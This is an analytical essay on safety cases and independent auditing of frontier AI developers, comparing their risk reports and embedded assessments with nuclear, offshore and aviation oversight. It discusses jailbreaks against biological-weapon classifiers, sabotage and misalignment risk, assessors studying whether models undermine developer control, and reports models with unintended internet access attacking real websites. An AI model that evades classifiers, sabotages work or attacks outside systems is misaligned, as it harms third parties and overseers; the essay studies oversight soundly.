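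Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in his 1990 report that the operator had not systematically assessed its major hazards and that government inspections had been superficial. Offshore rules at the time mostly prescribed specific equipment and procedures, so an operator could comply with them without considering how a large fire would develop. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, that its safety management was adequate, and that the crew would have a refuge and a way to escape. He also wanted to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case.

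AI developers now publish risk reports that make similar arguments, but the roles are different:

| | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | The licensed operator | The operator's own independent assessors and ONR | ONR, for the most important steps |
| Offshore platform | The operator | HSE | HSE |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for one section | Anthropic |

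The problem with this arrangement, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic both promises to make a good argument and decides what counts as one.

### A case about novices and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains most of the material for a safety case that Claude Opus 4.6 does not materially help a novice make a known biological weapon.

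The simplest argument would be that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, even without safeguards. Anthropic had tested this in a trial with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times, and every plan contained a critical failure.

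That result supports the claim only weakly. Anthropic gave the 63% a margin of 13 points either way, and a score at the top of that range would be about three times the control group's, which is over the limit. Opus 4.6 is also more capable than Opus 4, and Anthropic did not repeat the trial with it. The company said it could not be confident that such models were harmless without safeguards, so it gave them stronger protections, including classifiers that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. (The argument from inability works better for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored only 42%.)

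The case for Opus 4.6 therefore has to rest on the safeguards. Anthropic did not set it out as a table, but its argument can be divided like this:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice would need the model's help for weeks or months | Consultations with biosecurity experts | A single session yields a plan that the novice can follow alone |
| The classifiers block that help, and reliable ways round them are rare | More than 100 outside hackers a month search for jailbreaks, and Anthropic knows of no public one that works on most dangerous questions | Somebody has such a jailbreak and keeps it secret |
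| Only vetted people can use the model without the classifiers | Manual vetting of customers and a watch for leaked access keys | An unvetted group has access too |
| Nobody can steal a copy of the model | Security controls on the stored copies | A government or a skilled insider steals one |
| There is no other way to get the help | A list of eight routes that an attacker might take | The list is incomplete |

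Anthropic raised several of these doubts itself. It wrote that it had no confident view on whether a novice could benefit from a single session, though it expected the classifiers to reduce the risk in that case too. It pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the forbidden questions, which gives them a reason to report what they find. Its investigators found no jailbreaks for sale, but it acknowledged that they might simply have failed to get into the places where criminals sell them. It had also taken longer than it hoped to fix reported jailbreaks, and its security was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed attackers. After weighing all this, Anthropic rated its contribution to the risk as "very low but not negligible".

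### The doubt that turned out to be true

The sub-claim about vetted people was false when Anthropic published the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that about 50,000 contractors who rated the company's models had used them without the blocking classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record to alert anyone.

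Anthropic disclosed this in its next risk report, in August. It had used another of its models to search the conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real danger, but reasoned that one such gap made others more likely. It changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

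This could happen even if the evidence in the February report was correct. Anthropic could vet every customer carefully and the sub-claim could still be false, because Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms. This is the problem of the incomplete hazard list again, and it is especially dangerous in a safety case because readers see a well-supported answer to every question listed and no sign that a question is missing.

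### What developers have published, and what reviewers disputed

Anthropic has published the most documents of this kind. Its first was a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work (Anthropic, 2025), which it edited after comments from an internal team and METR. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic then published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and the wider *Risk Report* in February 2026, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a 186-page risk report in August.

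METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It covers companies rather than individual models.

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In the second review, METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning its ability to detect a misaligned model.

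It disagreed with Anthropic about automated research. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it was far from able to do all the work of AI researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, slightly above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them thought the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

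METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises these objections:

- The most sceptical answer available was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. Somebody who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as somebody who thought it was zero.
- Five people had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, which could have put pressure on them to report a lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no".
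- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's argument ruled out only full automation.
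- Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, but gave no argument that AI research would come first.

The last two objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect, because they concern the argument rather than the evidence. A list of required tests would probably not have revealed them.

Anthropic agreed to correct the count, and METR removed that objection from an updated review. METR still found the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use could not have supported the decision to release Opus 4.6, because it only became available after the release.

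METR gave Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. Nearly three weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its system card for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the reviews did not cover. METR also had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological weapons. Even if it had, it might not have discovered that the classifiers were missing, since Anthropic did not know this when it wrote the report.

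The August report, in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", drew a different kind of criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for disclosing so much but found many of its arguments weak. Anthropic's report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that staff would stop it. Mowshowitz objected that a company can deal with the eight dangers it thought of and still be unprepared for others.

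He also questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a model misbehaving. In 141,006 runs of its tests, models had unintended internet access. Models attacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only when it searched its old records after similar problems at OpenAI.

### The Nimrod, and arguments written backwards

A safety case can also make people less careful. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

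BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years before the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on the case would have prevented the accident. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The analysis of the part of the aircraft where the fire started contained serious errors. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly, and the ministry's project team accepted it.

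The Nimrod safety case therefore had an author, a reviewer and someone to accept it, as Cullen had wanted for oil platforms. The process failed because everyone in it already believed the aircraft was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) as the main hazards of assurance work.

Anthropic's survey had some of the same weaknesses. Its wording suggested the expected answer, and the company followed up only with people who had answered differently. METR found no reason to think the follow-up put strong pressure on them, and Anthropic may well have been right about what they meant. It would have been fairer to follow up with some of the people who gave the reassuring answer too.

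A company can also keep its conclusion by changing the claim. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but by August it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give attackers significant help, but says they do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was vague, so there may have been good reasons for the change. But unless the company also reports the result under the old definition, readers can't tell whether the new one is better or just convenient.

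Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe, and to make them short enough for the people who operate the aircraft to use. He also called for an independent military aviation regulator, which the government set up in 2010. AI developers already use the word "risk" in the titles of their reports, but Anthropic's February report is more than 100 pages long and its August report is longer.

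### Looking for reasons to reject the case

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, is meant to counter confirmation bias by making authors challenge their own argument. Its central tool is the defeater, a stated doubt about any part of the case, such as those in the last column of the table about Opus 4.6. Authors must either refute each defeater with an argument and evidence or openly accept it as residual risk. Defeaters stay in the finished case so that reviewers who have a doubt can see whether it has already been considered.

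The approach also requires that the main claim must follow if all the sub-claims are true. When an author divides a claim into parts, a side-claim has to state that the parts cover everything, and it needs its own support. In the Opus 4.6 case, the side-claim is that there is no other way to get the help. To prove it, Anthropic would have had to ask who could reach the model, including staff, contractors and partners, and not just which customers had exemptions.

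Authors must also ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what they already believed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that reliable jailbreaks are rare. If they are rare, there is a 95% chance that investigators will find none for sale. If they are common but criminals hide them well, there might still be a 70% chance of finding none. An unsuccessful search then raises the belief that they are rare only to

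0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 58%

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a result that fits the claim can be poor evidence for it when the result would have fitted the opposite claim nearly as well.

Finally, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic tried something similar in August, when it had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of part of the risk report with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for removing an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This is a quick way to find omissions, but it can't replace a human reviewer, because a model from the same family might share the blind spots of the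 models that the report is about.

Assurance 2.0 does not suit every part of an AI safety case. In it, Bloomfield and Rushby want a conclusion to be indefeasible, meaning that they can't conceive of any new information that would change it. No developer can reach that standard for the behaviour of a frontier model, because anyone can imagine a new jailbreak. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the available tests give very low confidence, and that AI lacks theories for getting "from something measured to something useful". A perfectly organised argument doesn't make up for that, but it would show that several doubts have no answer yet, which a regulator would want to know before accepting the case.

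The strict rules are more practical for the software and procedures around the model. Engineers can check whether every request passes through a classifier by tracing each path a request can take through ordinary code. They could have confirmed or refuted the doubt about unvetted users in February without understanding how Opus 4.6 works.

Defeaters can also reveal when several sub-claims depend on one belief, which is an argument's equivalent of a common-cause failure. Much of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment relies on the claim that its models can't do much in secret. If that claim is false, the lack of observed sabotage is weak evidence, and so are many of the test results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges this dependence.

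Keeping a safety case up to date is a harder problem. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update AI cases often and automate some of the work, though they admit that some of the tools are immature. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, but its models and safeguards change more often than that. A developer could keep the argument and its defeaters as a permanent record and recheck only the parts that a change affects. For example, adding a new contractor platform would mean rechecking who can use the model without classifiers, but not how long a novice needs help.

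## Who checks the developer: independence, access and pay

QinetiQ's careless endorsement of the Nimrod safety case shows that appointing an independent reviewer isn't enough. A reviewer is useful only if they can see the evidence, have time to study it and lose nothing by disagreeing. Industries with dangerous products have tried several ways to meet these conditions, and some have failed badly.

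### How independent the reviewer must be

IEC 61508, the industrial standard with four safety integrity levels, requires somebody other than the designers to judge whether a safety system is good enough. The minimum distance between this assessor and the designers grows with the level:

| Safety integrity level | Who may assess the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | A different person |
| 2 | A different person or a different department |
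| 3 | A different department or a different organisation |
| 4 | A different organisation |

At Levels 2 and 3, the more distant assessor is preferred when the company has little experience of similar designs or the design is unusually complex or new. Frontier models are complex and new, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so by the standard's logic an outside organisation would assess these models. But the standard lets the company choose and pay that organisation.

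### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

The NRC usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear site and moves them on after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Its rules have long required the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

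The NRC employs the inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. The industry therefore pays for its own inspection, but no company can choose its inspector or stop paying one who finds problems.

Even so, resident inspectors can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. NRC staff had all the access they needed and had seen warning signs, such as filters clogged with rust, but had not put them together.

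### Operators who inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant and grades it. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn each other's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

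INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's peer review clearly had some influence by then, but only because the NRC had shut the plant.

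Nuclear utilities could share their secrets with little commercial risk because most sold electricity in separate territories. They also knew that one bad accident could close everybody's plants. AI developers may have a similar worry about accidents, but they compete directly for customers, and a reviewer from a rival company would learn what that rival wants to know. Independent evaluators are therefore more practical for them.

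### Private inspectors chosen by the manufacturer

For many products, the European Union leaves the checking to notified bodies, private or public organisations that a member state has judged competent. The manufacturer picks one and pays it. EU rules try to limit the resulting conflict of interest by forbidding notified bodies to link their assessors' pay to the number of assessments or their results.

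That did not stop the French company Poly Implant Prothèse from filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, and because it visited by appointment, staff could hide the silicone before each visit. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

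The EU's later rules for medical devices require an unannounced visit at least once every five years. They also stop a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and require it to disclose earlier refusals, so that it can't keep applying until one approves. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies check some high-risk AI products, but not general-purpose models.

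### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

An airliner has too many parts for the FAA to check every one, so the agency has long delegated some of its checks to engineers employed by the manufacturer. The FAA used to select these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, a broader authorisation let Boeing appoint the engineers itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

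The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed one of the two conditions needed to trigger it and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a false reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

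The FAA had delegated to Boeing the approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification and the group that set pilot training did not. That group agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA also didn't know how pilots might react. Boeing's assessment assumed that they would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

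The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016 of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The FAA could in principle have taken back any check it had delegated, but it had no reason to take back the assessment of MCAS because its engineers believed the software was much weaker than it was.

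A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. Those employees can speak to the agency directly, and managers may not interfere with their delegated work. The FAA may not delegate checks on critical design features until it has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

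The reform has only partly helped. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect unit members' pay and furlough ranking.

### A scale for audits of AI developers

The FAA could delegate safety checks because it had the power to do them itself. AI developers have mostly done their own checking from the start. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a profession of private auditors, with access to confidential information, who would verify developers' claims about safety and security. Their audits would cover the whole company, including its computers, governance and internal use of AI.

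The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they can give, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
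| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is difficult to achieve because an auditor who wants to rule out deception has to know, for example, that the logs are complete, that the model being tested is the one the company uses, and that no other model is running in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are beyond both current technology and current organisations, and recommend funding research and early trials.

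Anthropic's contractor problem illustrates how the lower levels differ. The company mistakenly believed that only vetted people could use its models without classifiers, and an AAL-1 auditor who relied on its account would probably have repeated the mistake. An AAL-2 auditor might have looked for every route to the models and found the contractors' platforms. Even AAL-4's protection against deception would have added little, because no one was lying.

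Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of those conditions stopped holding. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the findings.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the proposal's many authors. These organisations already evaluate AI developers and would probably gain work from the proposal. Their staff are also among the people who best know what a developer can hide, so the possible gain is no reason to reject the idea. But outsiders should probably set the rules on auditors' independence.

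### What evaluators could see and publish in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by GovAI, an AI governance research group, explains that such access matters because much of the risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally. Most evaluators had tested models from outside the company, before release. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear routes for escalating concerns.

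Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

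A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, and each has its own assignment:

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
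| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; some findings will be public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and study selected internal tests and records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce says they do not have employee-like access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

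OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who check its work, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is understandable for a company with valuable secrets, but it is the opposite of the reform that followed the 737 MAX crashes, under which the FAA approves the people who check Boeing's work.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team from Apollo Research will study training, testing and internal use under rules that limit its access. Conversations with staff are restricted too. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and argued that employees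 help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Nuclear inspectors can approach a worker unannounced, but an AI employee who wants to report a problem to Apollo has to accept that the company will know about the conversation. The Boeing survey suggests that the employees with the most worrying information may also have the most to lose.

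Assessors also find it hard to publish what they learn from employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can use such information publicly only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but a true report that only one person can support may never be published.

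The most important restriction on Transluce is that its staff can't publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models, though they will test at least one. If they found that the internal model deceived its users and the released one did not, their public report could cover only the released model. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the model's developers would at least see them. GovAI's main argument for embedding evaluators was that they could investigate internal use, so it is odd to keep these results from the public.

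*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could use at once, but much less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers. METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of whenever a model comes out. It tested public models and models the companies had shared, and combined the results with published documents and information from the companies. It used this evidence to assess whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without human permission. METR also prepared private reports, and the companies had a say in what it could disclose.

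This procedure avoids the rush to finish testing before a launch, which limited AISI's tests of Astra. It also makes companies easier to compare because several answer the same questions in the same period. Its weakness is that each company joins voluntarily and could leave after a bad report.

### When the evidence stays secret

The first major result from METR's work inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice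 as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, which is broader than the set categories it described in October. The work started in August, so METR may have been operating under older terms.

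Readers can check some of the reasoning. METR published an analysis of benchmark scores, in which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is so wide that METR must have relied heavily on the hidden evidence to narrow it, so readers have little with which to check its judgement.

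METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them. It listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. In March, it also saw the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged whether the company's reasons for each kind of redaction were sound. This arrangement is a useful safeguard against a company hiding only the unfavourable evidence, but it doesn't help a scientist who wants to test METR's interpretation of that evidence.

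### Unpaid, but still dependent

OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, though it covers computing costs and provides equipment. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, but received free use of Anthropic's models. Working without a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an evaluator softens a report to keep a client.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. METR could not do this kind of work without it, and Anthropic can decide not to invite METR back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if a report angers OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem in its criteria, which exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

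*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

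METR's record counts against the charge that it just goes along with Anthropic. In the spring, it called the evidence in one part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That finding is awkward to publish while working in Anthropic's offices. But the record can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the friendships, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the main conclusion both times.

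The criticism about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public agency, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will use most of the results to improve their models. Such work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to what an engineer does for a manufacturer than to what an inspector does, and OpenAI should not count it as an independent check.

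### Taking the choice away from the developer

Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and that a competent auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer can privately hire three auditors and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

provided that their mistakes are independent. None of the three has to be dishonest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. Announcing each audit before it starts would also help, because people would notice if a report never appeared. Transluce and Apollo both announced theirs in advance.

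A stronger remedy is a clearinghouse that assigns the auditor and pays the fee from a common fund. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

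The economists changed several things at once, so the assignment may account for only part of this effect. The repeat measurements were probably important, and it is easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's smoke than of an AI developer's safety culture. Assignment also faces a political obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate backed a plan to assign credit-rating agencies to certain investments, after agencies paid by the issuers had given high ratings to bad mortgage securities. The final law required a study instead, and the regulator never introduced the scheme.

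A clearinghouse for AI would need more evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can examine a training run competently, and one of them helped to design it, the clearinghouse can choose at random only between the other two. At first, a clearinghouse would make more sense for narrower jobs that more organisations are qualified to do, such as testing safeguards or repeating a published benchmark.

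Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects and can punish firms that audit listed companies. Companies still pay their auditors, but the auditors know that an inspector may examine their work. In 2023 the board's staff found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined. They deliberately look at risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but even an old profession with detailed rules seems to need checking.

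An overseer could be useful before there are many evaluators. For example, it could read the unredacted version of METR's report and tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. That would provide a second opinion on both the evaluator and the developer, though a few more people would see confidential information.

Accreditation would come earlier and determine who may call themselves an auditor. The proposed programme has tiers and specialities, so a team could qualify to examine cybersecurity without qualifying to examine biological risks. This would make it harder for a firm to sell reassurance without real expertise. But the accreditor has to be able to recognise good work, and accreditation doesn't guarantee it, since TÜV Rheinland was a kind of accredited body too. If accreditors reward tidy paperwork because it's easiest to inspect, large consulting firms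 may qualify more easily than the small groups that have found most of the problems.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor, so that nobody audits their old colleagues or softens a report in the hope of a job. American law already makes an accounting firm wait a year before auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers came from the firm's audit team. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A rule that covered the whole industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A rule limited to the former employer would exclude far fewer, but it would let a former OpenAI employee who still owned OpenAI shares audit Anthropic, despite having a financial interest in a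 competitor.

None of these measures deals with access. A developer could still refuse access to an auditor who is accredited, randomly assigned and free of conflicts of interest.

### Simulating the evaluation market

Experiments like the one in Gujarat take years. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues tried a faster way to study how evaluation affects a whole industry. They simulated six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the organisations' decisions, such as how to divide a training budget, while in others the organisations followed fixed rules. Each run covered 40 monthly rounds, with 13 benchmarks by the end.

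In the simulation, every developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random error, with weights that no participant can see. Customer satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but with weights that reflect customers' needs.

A simplified example with two abilities shows how benchmark scores and customer satisfaction can differ. Suppose a model rates 0.9 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety. A benchmark gives reasoning a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so the model scores 0.82. Customers care about the two equally, so their satisfaction is 0.70. Raising either ability by 0.05 would increase satisfaction by 0.025, but the score would rise by 0.04 for reasoning and only 0.01 for safety. A developer that wants to climb the rankings will therefore choose to improve reasoning, even if it has no intention of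 cheating.

Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test what happens when the evaluator keeps the questions and their weighting private. This narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few where the private version happened to give more credit to abilities that customers needed less. Secrecy can stop developers from aiming at the test, but the test may still reward the wrong abilities.

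The researchers present their results as hypotheses to investigate, because they set the customers' needs by hand and partly built the gap into the design. The study doesn't test any remedy for evaluators' dependence, because its evaluator scores every developer neutrally and no developer hires or dismisses it. Someone could add hiring and dismissal to the design, and the researchers list the effects of evaluator independence among the questions that are hard to study in other ways.

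### Too few evaluators, and no settled method

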